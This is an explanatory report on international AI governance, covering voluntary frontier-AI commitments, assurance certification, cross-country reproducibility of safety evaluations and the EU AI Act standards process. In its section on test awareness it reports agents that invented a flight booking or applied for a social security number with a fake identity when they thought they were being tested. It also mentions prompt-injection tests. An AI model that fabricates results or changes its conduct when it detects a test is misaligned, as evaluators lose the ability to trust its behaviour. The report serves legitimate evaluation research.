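G7 leaders published a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023, after talks they called the Hiroshima process. Its 11 actions include testing models before and after release, protecting them from theft and reporting their limits. Governments didn't promise to enforce the code, so its effect depends on companies reporting honestly and on people reading the reports.

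The OECD launched a reporting framework for the code in February 2025. Organisations answer a common set of questions about how they identify and manage risks, handle incidents and label AI-generated content. Twenty organisations took part in the first round, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and several large Japanese companies. The OECD found that the bigger technology companies tended to use more advanced methods, such as hiring people to attack their models.

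The answers are useful for comparing companies' practices, but they are mostly free text and the OECD doesn't verify them. Two developers can both report that they test whether their models help people make biological weapons, even if one ran a few automated questions and the other paid specialists to test for months. To turn the framework into a test standard, governments would have to ask for the method, the model version and the result, and someone would need the power to check the answers.

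The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were more demanding. Sixteen companies, later 20, promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in February 2025. Each company would set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless reduced. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published safety policies in March 2025. That is 60% of the signatories, which is good for a voluntary promise but poor given that it had a deadline. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its commitments because it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro months earlier without promptly publishing detailed information about its safety tests. Google replied that it was keeping its promises, and nobody was responsible for settling the dispute.

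Governments did less well than the companies. At Seoul, 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risk, but they had produced none by the February summit. The lasting result of the commitments is probably the published framework, which the EU's code and the three American state laws have since adopted.

On 21 September 2026, the leaders of Norway and Finland launched a statement with a more ambitious list of demands. The text is in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It asks for three things:

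- Companies should have transparent safety protocols, with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments should develop and coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and give every region access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should build on existing bodies and explore a new institution that could set standards and verify compliance.

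At launch, the signatories were leaders or ministers from 20 countries (Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates) and the president of the European Commission. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later. The United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India had not signed. The statement remained open to other leaders.

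The signatories call for "mandatory" testing, but they address that demand to companies, and none of them promises to pass a law. Australia, Canada and Singapore had no law that required such tests, so their leaders were asking companies to accept a duty that their own governments hadn't imposed. A sympathetic reader could take the statement as a sign that laws will follow, though it would be better evidence of that if it included a date.

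Seven weeks later, on 9 November, a partly different group met in Paris. The Élysée published the group's text as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists the signatories. The governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The United States again did not sign, and neither did Google, Meta or xAI, which are among the largest American developers.

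Its most useful promise is to publish the non-sensitive findings of evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. The repository could hold test protocols, benchmarking tools and results. Signatories also want a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with technical standards that keep up with new capabilities, and they think the Network of AI safety institutes could help make results comparable. If they do this, the outside laboratory in the Alder example could publish its biological test in a form that officials in London and Tokyo could compare with other tests.

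The developers promise to disclose known risks and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They also promise mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. This coverage of training and internal use goes beyond the EU's rules, which mostly depend on a company putting a model on the market. However, a company that has published a model's weights can't shut down the copies on other people's computers.

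A weaker passage commits the signatories to "strict compliance" with safety standards that competent national authorities establish or recognise. This currently requires little of Britain, Canada and Japan, where no authority has yet set compulsory safety standards for frontier models. The signatories will also explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help with incident reporting. The declaration sets no deadlines and assigns nobody to monitor progress.

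Separately, the White House and major developers agreed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities in September 2026. LaCasse reports that the developers have until 31 December to set up internal safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators, and until 31 January 2027 to set up internal controls and independent committees to review compliance. LaCasse calls the deadlines binding but found no penalty for missing them. Even so, outsiders will be able to ask in February whether each company has its committee, whereas the Paris signatories could take years to build their repository and still meet their commitment.

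The eight have rarely all signed the same text. This table compares four of the agreements, using the launch list for the September statement:

| | AI convention | 2023 security guidelines | September 2026 Call | Paris Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Ratified | No, though several members joined | Commission president signed | No, though three members signed |
| UK | Signed | Yes | No | Yes |
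| US | Signed | Yes | No | No |
| Canada | Signed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Japan | Signed | Yes | No | Yes |
| South Korea | No | Yes | No | No |
| Singapore | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Australia | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Only Canada joined all four. The security guidelines drew the widest support, perhaps because they required so little of governments, but also because agencies that already trusted each other wrote them.

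### Assurance

ISO/IEC 42001 is the closest thing to a common assurance standard that all eight could use now. A company that adopts it decides which of its activities the standard will cover, assesses their risks and effects on people, and assigns responsibility for dealing with them. It then compares its controls with the standard's list of 38 and explains any it leaves out. It must also check its own work and correct problems. An outside body can audit the company and issue a certificate, usually for three years with yearly checks. Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic were among the early holders.

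Suppose the vendor of the hiring tool seeks an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. It sets its own minimum impact ratio at 0.60, records its reasons and tests every release against that figure. The tool scores 0.70 and passes. An auditor could not use the standard to insist on 0.80 unless a law or contract required a higher ratio. The vendor could also limit the certificate to one department, so an employer should check that it covers the team that built the tool.

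The certificate still has some value. An organised company is more likely to notice when a new version treats women worse, and it will have records that an investigator can use. A regulator could accept the certificate as evidence of good management and ask separately for test results.

A certificate's reliability depends on the body that issued it. For the first year and a half, certifiers had to work from general rules for auditing management systems. In July 2025 ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, a standard specifically for certifiers, which covers what auditors need to know about AI and how much time they should allow. Accreditation bodies can assess certifiers against it, which gives a buyer in Singapore some reason to trust a certificate from Canada. The standard applies only to audits of management systems, so it doesn't cover fairness or safety tests.

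Britain wants to raise professional standards among people who carry out any kind of AI assurance. In its 2025 roadmap, the government considered certifying individuals, certifying methods and accrediting companies. It chose to start with individuals, partly because the technical standards that the other two options need aren't mature. It plans for a group of outside organisations to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, which could lead to a professional register or certificate. The government also promised £11 million for new assurance methods.

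Qualifying assessors first makes sense while the tests keep changing, because a skilled assessor can learn a new method faster than a committee can approve one. But AI assessors mostly lack the kind of common rules that accountants have. Britain would also have to persuade its partners to accept the qualification, or an assessor who qualified in London might have to qualify again in Seoul.

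## Can a safety test done in one country be relied on in another?

Even if South Korea accepted an assessor who had qualified in the UK, its officials would want to know whether a Korean laboratory would get the same results, and often they can't tell yet. A regulator could reasonably use a well-documented foreign test as evidence, but not a foreign pass mark, because governments haven't agreed what score is safe enough.

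Anyone who applies the same formula to the same records will get the hiring tool's impact ratio of 0.70. A frontier model's results are harder to reproduce, because the model can answer the same question differently each time and its score also depends on choices the tester makes.

### Five things that change a score

To repeat an AI evaluation, a second tester needs the same tasks, prompt, scoring method and exact model version, and has to give the model the same tools and computing time.

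*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports how much several of these matter. In a joint exercise that ended in July 2025, testers from Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office gave two openly released models, E and F, hacking puzzles from two public benchmarks. They then changed one setting at a time.

The choice of tasks affected scores the most. At one setting, Model E solved about 67% of the puzzles in the Intercode benchmark but only about 10% of those in Cybench, a harder benchmark. Faulty tasks also distort scores. The instructions for one Intercode puzzle said to open "encrypt.txt" when the file was named "encrypt.py", and four out of ten attempts failed as a result.

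Changing the prompt had a smaller effect. When testers added a worked example and told Model F to reason step by step, its Intercode score fell from 56.5% to 50.8%. Across the whole exercise, the effect of prompts wasn't statistically significant.

Removing a tool also had little effect on the success rate, because the models found workarounds, such as running Python through the command line. But without its Python tool, Model F used about 120 times as many tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) on Intercode. Under a tight token limit, it would probably have failed many of the puzzles it solved.

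Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Raising it from 0.55 to 1.15 cut Model E's average Intercode score by about 39% but hardly affected Model F's. The exercise's list of key findings mistakenly swaps the two models, so an official who read only that list would draw the wrong conclusion about both.

Scoring was more of a problem in the other half of the exercise, which tested whether AI agents would commit fraud or leak private data. Two other AI models graded the agents' behaviour, and human graders disagreed with them in 15–41% of cases, depending on the language and the grading model. The AI graders were usually more lenient. For example, when an agent started a criminal task and then paused to ask the user a question, human graders counted that as a failure, but some of the AI graders passed it.

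Two institutes that enter the same model name could still test different versions of the model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* that different companies may serve the same model with materially different capabilities. For instance, one company may compress the model to save money or limit how much text it can take in at once.

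### When is a gap too big to be luck?

Suppose two institutes test the same model. Each draws its own random sample of 200 tasks from the same large pool and runs the model once on each task. The first institute finds a success rate of 60%, and the second finds 70%.

Some of this gap could be due to chance, because one sample of tasks may be easier than the other. The standard error measures the typical size of this chance variation. For a success rate *p* on *n* tasks, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which gives about 3.5 percentage points for the first institute and 3.2 for the second. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the squares of these two standard errors, or about 4.7 points.

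The gap of 10 points is therefore about 2.1 standard errors. If the institutes were measuring the same thing, chance would produce a gap at least this large only about 3.5% of the time. A difference in method is a more likely explanation. For example, the second institute may have given the model better tools or accepted partial solutions.

If each institute ran 50 tasks, the standard error of the difference would be 9.5 points, and a 10-point gap could easily be due to chance. Each institute would need about 720 tasks to distinguish a five-point gap from chance by the same rough standard of two standard errors.

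Statistics can't show which institute is right or why their results differ. To find out, the institutes could swap one part of the test at a time. The first institute could start by scoring the second's saved transcripts with its own method. If it also got 70%, the scoring wouldn't be the cause, and it could then rerun the second institute's tasks with its own tools. Rescoring takes few resources and doesn't require access to the model, but it is impossible if the second institute kept only its final score.

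### The Network and its joint tests

The Network first met in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with the United States as its first chair, according to DataGuidance's *Departments of Commerce and State launch International Network of AI Safety Institutes*. Its ten members are the eight likely partners (Australia, Canada, the EU, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US) plus France and Kenya.

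The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* records that, at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members adopted the current name and Britain became coordinator. The new name omits the word "safety", which the British and American institutes had already dropped from theirs. The American institute takes part partly to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). Members can agree on how to calculate a standard error without sharing that aim.

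In the first joint exercise, in October and November 2024, American, British and Singaporean teams tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on school mathematics, reading comprehension and a set of questions in 14 languages. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes acknowledged that the first two benchmarks were probably saturated, meaning that leading models all scored too well to be told apart. The teams mainly wanted to learn how to run a test together. TechRepublic's *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* reports that they learned minor differences in method can affect the results, and the Korea AI Safety Institute also lists the need to align methods as a lesson.

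Singapore, Japan and the UK led the second exercise, which examined whether test results change with the language used (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, 2025). Singapore put more than 6,000 prompts to two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) has separate chapters on languages including Cantonese, Farsi and Kiswahili. The automated grader's grades differed from people's on 15.0% of the answers in Telugu and 18.9% in Japanese, so a Japanese regulator shouldn't rely on them unless people check a sample.

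One half of the third exercise included the hacking puzzles, and the other gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Depending on the language, the larger agent behaved safely in about 33–57% of the tasks and the smaller one in about 14–35%. Only the larger agent did best in English.

These exercises show less about repeatability than their size suggests, because institutes often marked answers that another institute had generated instead of running the test themselves. Marking the same answers shows whether institutes agree about them, but not whether a second laboratory would get the same ones. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) records what each institute did in all three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran its main tests. Eight of the ten members ran a model in at least one exercise, but there is no record of Canada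 or Kenya doing so. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, but Singapore ran them. The United States gave only advice in the second exercise and took no part in the third.

The American and British institutes both tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in December 2024. According to NIST, they ran "separate but complementary tests". This covers more than repeating one test would, but it can't show whether either institute made a mistake.

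### Singapore and Korea run the same test

A smaller exercise in June 2026 came much closer to a real replication. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents in Realistic Scenarios* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 12 ordinary tasks involving confidential information. In one, an agent had to arrange a meeting with another company without revealing that its own side was thinking of suing.

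The Singaporean and Korean institutes used the same scenarios, scoring criteria, AI grader and three models, but built their testing software independently. The models are labelled A, B and C for this exercise only. Each institute wrote six of the 12 scenarios and ran every model ten times on all 12. The table shows how often each model did everything correctly and safely.

| Scenarios written by | Model | Singapore's result | Korea's result |
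|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A | 10 of 60 (17%) | 9 of 60 (15%) |
| Singapore | B | 35 of 60 (58%) | 21 of 60 (35%) |
| Singapore | C | 14 of 60 (23%) | 16 of 60 (27%) |
| Korea | A | 12 of 56 (21%) | 12 of 60 (20%) |
| Korea | B | 20 of 55 (36%) | 19 of 60 (32%) |
| Korea | C | 10 of 52 (19%) | 11 of 60 (18%) |

Five of the six pairs of results are within five points of each other, which is encouraging. The other pair is 23 points apart, or about 2.6 standard errors by the formula above. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in at least one of six comparisons only about 5% of the time.

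The institutes agreed about Model B's safety but disagreed about how often it finished the work correctly. The model met every safety criterion in all 60 of Singapore's runs on these scenarios and in 59 of Korea's. An official who only wanted to know whether Model B leaks data could have relied on either institute, but a company deciding whether to buy it would have got quite different answers from the two.

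Baek and colleagues didn't establish what caused the gap. Singapore relied more on simulated tools and Korea more on live ones. The customer, played by another AI model, talked to the agent directly in Singapore, while in Korea the agent had to call up the customer to ask something.

Another difference comes partly from which runs Singapore counted. Model C did the Korean scenarios correctly in 65% of Singapore's runs but only 50% of Korea's. Singapore had left out eight runs that hit its limit on the number of steps. Counting them as failures lowers Singapore's figure to 57% and removes more than half of the gap.

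The AI grader did far better than the AI graders in 2025. People who checked a sample agreed with it on 99.3% of criteria in Singapore's runs and 95.6% in Korea's. The institutes asked it narrow yes-or-no questions, such as whether any email disclosed an API key (a password for software) rather than "sensitive information". The two exercises used different models and tasks, so the wording may not explain all the improvement. Still, a test standard could easily require such questions.

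### What the institutes have agreed on paper

*International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists eight points that network members agreed on in San Diego. They agreed that evaluators should state what a test is for, describe it fully enough for others to repeat, and choose settings that suit its purpose. Evaluators should also check their results for errors, report each test separately, explain the main findings in plain language, estimate the uncertainty, and consider different languages and cultures.

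Few scientists would object to any of this. The five questions that members left open are harder:

- Does a test need a risk model, meaning a theory of how the measured ability could lead to harm?
- What should evaluators do first when money and time are short?
- Which details should they publish, and which should they keep secret?
- How flexible should a standard report template be?
- How should they test a complete AI system, including its tools and safeguards, and not just the model inside it?

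The Network completed its first best practice document at its July 2026 meeting in Seoul. Members published separate papers on three of the open questions around the same time, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). France's institute, for example, advises evaluators with few resources to start by asking which decision a test will inform and what result would change that decision.

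The document is voluntary guidance for outside evaluators who run existing, automatically graded tests. It builds on draft American guidance from NIST. These are its main recommendations:

| Subject | What evaluators should do | How that helps a foreign regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Define the ability they want to measure and what the test leaves out | A narrow result can't pass for a broad one |
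| Benchmark | Inspect the tasks, their number and difficulty, and the chance that models trained on them | A high score is less likely to come from memorised answers |
| Automated grading | Decide whether it suits the purpose, and compare it with human grading on a representative sample | Lenient graders come to light |
| Comparisons | Score every model in the same way, but adapt prompts if the aim is to find each model's best performance | Differences in scores reflect the models and not the graders |
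| Tuning | Adjust prompts and settings on different tasks from those that produce the final score | Evaluators can't inflate a score by practising on the final tasks |
| Settings | Record the temperature, the reasoning effort, the company serving the model and whether safeguards were on | Another institute can copy the set-up |
| Repeated attempts | Run each task several times and explain how the attempts combine into a score | Readers know what the percentage means |
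| Test code | Number each version and document its known limitations | Everyone can tell which test produced the result |
| Logs | Keep full records of inputs, outputs and grading, with the exact model version | Another institute can rescore the answers |
| Trial runs | Start small, and investigate if scores differ much from published ones | Software faults and degraded copies of the model come to light |
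| Uncertainty | Give standard errors or a similar measure | Officials can judge whether a gap is luck |
| Cheating | Read transcripts, and cut off internet access that the task doesn't need | A model that looked up the answers doesn't get credit for solving the task |
| Test awareness | Report any sign that a model recognised the test | Readers know that its behaviour in real use may differ |

Using tasks for tuning leaves fewer for the final score. As a rule of thumb, the Network suggests using 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. An institute with 200 tasks would have only 40 to 60 left for the final score, too few to reliably detect the 10-point gap in the earlier example. The Network adds that the absolute number of tasks usually matters more than the percentages. A formal standard should therefore set a minimum number of tasks for the final score.

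Test scores also depend on how many attempts a model is allowed. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each task every time it tries. Its average score is 20%, but if evaluators give it ten attempts and count any success, its expected score is 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Both figures are correct, but the 89% is more useful to officials assessing the risk from a hacker who can keep trying, while the 20% is more useful when a hospital needs the right answer the first time.

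The document doesn't cover how to interpret results. It also leaves out attacks on safeguards, the problems specific to testing agents, what a model tends to do when nobody asks for a particular behaviour, and uplift (how much a model helps a real person cause harm). These subjects matter most for frontier safety. Members plan to pay particular attention to agents next.

### Problems that repeating a test can't solve

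Two institutes can get identical results and both be wrong if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. More laboratories could have repeated those tests and still passed the cars. Researchers found the problem by measuring emissions on the road.

AI models can recognise tests without being programmed to. In the 2025 exercise, Seah and colleagues found at least seven English-language cases in which agents seemed aware of being in a simulation. One agent created a fake identity, used it to apply for a social security number and described this as an exercise. In the Singapore–Korea test, an agent that couldn't open a flight booking site invented a reservation "since this is a demo/test environment".

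In these cases the agents became less careful, so they may have behaved worse in the tests than they would in real use. A model could equally behave better when it recognises a test. Evaluators can search transcripts for remarks about being tested, but the Network cautions that a model may recognise a test without saying so. Test awareness therefore limits how far regulators can rely on any certificate, and they probably also need to monitor how models behave after release, as they do with cars.

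Saturation is easier to deal with if governments expect it. If every leading model scores 99%, a regulator can't use a pass mark of 95% to tell which models are more dangerous. An agreement that names a particular benchmark could be out of date within months, so it should also specify who can replace the benchmark and how. Institutes would have to run the old and new tests side by side for a while to compare new models with earlier ones.

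Secrecy is a harder problem, because a foreign regulator can't judge the quality of test tasks it can't see. Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible, but would withhold details such as the tasks used to test a model's knowledge of biological weapons. Publishing these could help criminals and let developers train their models on the answers.

Institutes that trust each other could exchange secret tasks through secure channels. Otherwise, each could write its own tasks on the same subject and compare results, though any difference in results might then come from differences between the tasks. Either way, both institutes need access to the model. CAISI has agreements with the main American developers, but Britain's early access to American models is in dispute.

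Even a perfect test measures only what a model can do in the laboratory. The harm the model causes also depends on how much it adds to what people can do with existing tools (its "uplift"), how many people would try to misuse it, and how quickly defenders fix their systems. For example, a model that solves 70% of a set of hacking tasks may add little danger if criminals already do those tasks with free software.

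A model can also score well on a safety test because it lacks ability. In the 2025 exercise, hidden malicious instructions worked less well on agents in Farsi than in English. Canada's institute suspected that the models weren't good enough at following instructions in Farsi, and expected them to become less safe in that language as they improved. If so, a regulator who certified the Farsi version based on that result would have mistaken poor Farsi for safety, even though the measurement was correct.

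### What a regulator could accept today

Regulators could recognise each other's methods now. They could agree that an institute has run a competent test, of the kind the Network's document covers, if it shows that it followed the document. The EU's code of practice already calls for evaluations that others can reproduce, so EU regulators could probably accept a British or Japanese report as evidence if it met the Network's standard.

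They could also recognise each other's reports. A useful report would give the exact model version, the settings, the score, its uncertainty and, where secrecy allows, the full logs. The receiving institute could then rerun 50 randomly chosen tasks. If the reported score was 70%, a rerun with the same set-up would score below about 57% only around 2% of the time, so a lower result would be a good reason to question the report. This would cost much less than a new evaluation and would discourage careless work.

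Countries couldn't sensibly recognise a pass mark, because the Network hasn't set one and its guidance doesn't cover how to interpret a score. As with the hiring tool's impact ratio, two governments could accept the same figure and still make opposite decisions about the model.

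## How has the EU fared in turning its AI law into technical standards?

The EU has been slow. In May 2023 the European Commission asked for standards to support the AI Act, with a deadline of April 2025. As of December 2026 it has approved one, which covers how a company organises its work and doesn't set a pass mark for any AI system.

The Act is the largest trial so far of co-regulation in AI, in which the law sets the aims and penalties and private bodies write the detail. A committee of European standards bodies is writing the detail for high-risk systems, such as the hiring tool. A panel of independent experts wrote the detail for general-purpose models in less than a year.

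### From a request to a presumption of conformity

The Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but it doesn't give a figure or a method of measurement. A harmonised standard should supply that kind of detail. Producing one normally takes six steps:

1. The Commission sends CEN and CENELEC a formal request that lists the legal requirements the standards should cover.
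2. Experts in JTC 21, the two organisations' joint committee on AI, write the drafts. National standards bodies appoint the experts. Commission officials attend and advise on the law, but they don't draft or vote.
3. The draft goes to a public enquiry. People in any member country can comment, even if they don't belong to their national standards body, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation coordinates.
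4. The national bodies vote on the final text.
5. The Commission checks the standard against the Act and its own request.
6. If the standard passes, the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

Companies that follow a cited standard get the presumption of conformity. A regulator that doubts the hiring tool then has to prove that it breaks the law. Without a standard, the vendor has to show that the tool complies. The presumption applies only to the requirements that the standard covers, so a vendor that follows a standard on record-keeping still has to show that its data are good enough. Standards matter more to makers of some biometric systems, who can assess their own products if they apply harmonised standards but must otherwise hire an outside assessor.

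The European Commission has asked for standards on ten subjects: risk management, data quality, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.

The European Commission reviews the draft standards with a checklist, which it described in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Under the checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible. In February 2025, two months before the first deadline, about a dozen officials went through all the drafts. The Commission reports that they found problems with the level of technical detail, the way the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope.

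### Missed deadlines and a postponed law

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2021 | CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 |
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards by April 2025 |
| July 2024 | The EU publishes the final AI Act |
| June 2025 | The Commission replaces its request and sets a new deadline |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt emergency measures and aim for late 2026 |
| November 2025 | The Commission proposes to postpone the high-risk rules |
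| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt the first standard, EN 18286 |
| 27 July 2026 | The postponement takes effect |
| 14 October 2026 | EN 18286 starts to give a presumption of conformity |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules apply to uses such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules apply to AI built into certain regulated products that the Act lists |

The first deadline was never realistic, because it came nine months after the EU published the final Act, and before publication JTC 21 had been working from a bill that was still changing. The second deadline was August 2025 according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its researchers updated in October 2026, but August 2026 according to slides published by the Council of the EU. JTC 21 had finished none of the standards by the earlier date, and only the quality management standard by the later one.

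CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up the work. On 30 September 2025 they stopped registering new projects unrelated to the Commission's request, as ETUC's newsletter reported. Two weeks later they told JTC 21 to set up a small group of experts who were already involved, to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also allowed JTC 21 to skip the final vote on a standard if national bodies had supported it at the enquiry stage.

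This shortcut could delay corrections to a standard. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), if JTC 21 skips the vote, it will deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version. A consumer group that found a serious flaw might therefore have to wait for that version to see it fixed, unless it could persuade enough national bodies to vote against the draft.

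In November 2025 the Commission also proposed moving the law's deadline. Under its Digital Omnibus on AI, the high-risk rules for uses such as hiring would have started six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support were ready, or on 2 December 2027, whichever came first. Parliament and the Council of the EU replaced this with fixed dates. That was probably wise, because a start date that depended on the standards would have given companies on the committee a reason to work slowly.

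The European Union's final law, *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026), attributes a compliance burden "heavier than expected" to the delayed standards and slow preparation by national governments. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives 27 July as the date the law took effect, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have applied.

Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that EN 18286 was adopted in July and cited in October. The other requested standards were still in development in late October. The German enquiry on the risk management draft closed on 11 November, according to Germany's standards body (DIN, 2026). iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* lists January 2027 as the publication date for the cybersecurity standard. CEN and CENELEC will therefore miss their late-2026 target for at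 least some of the standards.

The same problem could return next year. The Commission cited EN 18286 about eleven and a half months after its public enquiry began. If the risk management standard takes as long, the Commission will cite it in late August 2027, leaving vendors about three months to adapt before the rules apply.

That is much less time than companies say they need. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) drew on interviews with 23 organisations about the Act and reported that providers needed at least 12 months to put the standards into practice. Companies have an interest in asking for more time, and 23 interviews can't represent all of Europe's vendors. But the schedule is too tight even if six months is enough.

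### Why ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough

CEN and CENELEC can adopt an international standard in full as a European one. ISO/IEC 42001, the process standard for managing AI, has existed since December 2023, so adopting it might have saved years. But the Commission ruled it unsuitable for the Act's requirements on quality management, because the standard and the Act have different aims and define "risk" differently.

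ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, which a company usually judges against its own objectives. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

Suppose the hiring tool has a fault that wrongly rejects 500 suitable women a year. The vendor thinks there is a 2% chance that someone will sue and win, which would cost it €300,000, so its expected loss is €6,000. Repairing the fault would cost €50,000. A vendor that considered only its own risks could record all this and leave the fault alone. Under the Act, the harm to the women counts whether or not anyone sues.

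Companies that follow ISO/IEC 42001 must also assess effects on people, though they largely decide for themselves what to do about those effects. The international standard omits some elements that the Act requires of a quality management system, such as a strategy for complying with the Act itself and a procedure for reporting serious incidents to the authorities.

JTC 21 therefore wrote its own standard. The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), has one set of definitions for management systems and another for the AI Act. Adam Leon Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that "quality" in this standard means compliance.

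CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) exaggerates in saying that the standard "changes everything". The standard gives vendors a clear way to meet one of the Act's duties, and it should make companies keep better records and notice problems sooner. But, like ISO/IEC 42001, it sets no minimum impact ratio. JTC 21 is working on a separate standard on bias.

A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has already done some of the work for EN 18286, but the certificate doesn't give it a presumption of conformity. The company could run one management system that meets both standards, though it would have to check the differences carefully.

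The EU's decision also makes a single worldwide standard less likely. In 2024 JTC 21 declined to develop two key standards jointly with ISO and IEC, according to ETUC's newsletter. If it had agreed, experts from Japan, Canada or Singapore could have helped to write them. The EU can, however, reasonably defend its decision under the WTO's exception for ineffective standards.

EN 18286 will still reach countries outside the EU, because CEN and CENELEC also have members in Britain, Norway and Switzerland. The British Standards Institution announced the standard in July in *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026). A British vendor can use it to prepare for European sales, but following it doesn't create a presumption of conformity under British law.

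### Who sits on the committee?

In *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported that of the 143 JTC 21 members it counted, 55% worked for companies or consultancies and 9% for civil society groups. The Commission, however, cites a survey by the committee's inclusiveness group in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts.

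The two findings may differ mainly because of how people were classified. A consultant who works alone could count as business in one and as independent in the other. Moving eight of the 143 members from business to independent would turn the business majority into a minority. Some people may also not have answered the survey.

Outsiders can't check which figure is better. CEN and CENELEC don't publish the experts' employers, and their code of conduct limits what participants can reveal about who said what. The Commission says even the committee's internal platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. The full survey results are also on that platform, which the public can't use.

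Counting the participants would not show who has the most influence. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. Large technology companies did not write EN 18286 alone. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group and contributed to the standard from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

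Large AI developers, however, can afford to take part more fully than most. The EU gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and the trade union confederation €366,000, and that money has to cover their work on standards for every kind of product. A large AI developer could easily pay several engineers to follow JTC 21 full time. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel found that start-ups and small companies also struggled to take part, so the imbalance is partly between large and small businesses.

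In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the clients that consultants represent, and the committee's minutes and working documents. It also asked for a better balance of interests, with rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups.

The Commission replied that the conflict-of-interest rules for those groups would exclude experts from companies that sell AI, so the committee would lose knowledge it needs. This is a good argument against excluding these experts, but not against naming their employers. On disclosure, the Commission said only that somebody would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

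The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of the standards before approving them. But she encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness and made several suggestions. These don't bind CEN and CENELEC, which are private organisations.

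### When a private standard becomes part of the law

The dispute over secrecy matters more because harmonised standards, unusually for technical standards, form part of EU law. The EU's Court of Justice ruled so in 2016, in a case brought by James Elliott Construction, an Irish builder, over stone that had swelled and damaged a building. The court held that it could therefore interpret the harmonised standard for the stone. It also said that the Commission must closely monitor how standards bodies write such standards.

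In March 2024 the court went further, ruling that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing some harmonised standards because people need to be able to read the law. Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, had asked the Commission for free copies of the standards, which were mostly on toy safety. The Commission had refused. CEN sells its standards through its national members.

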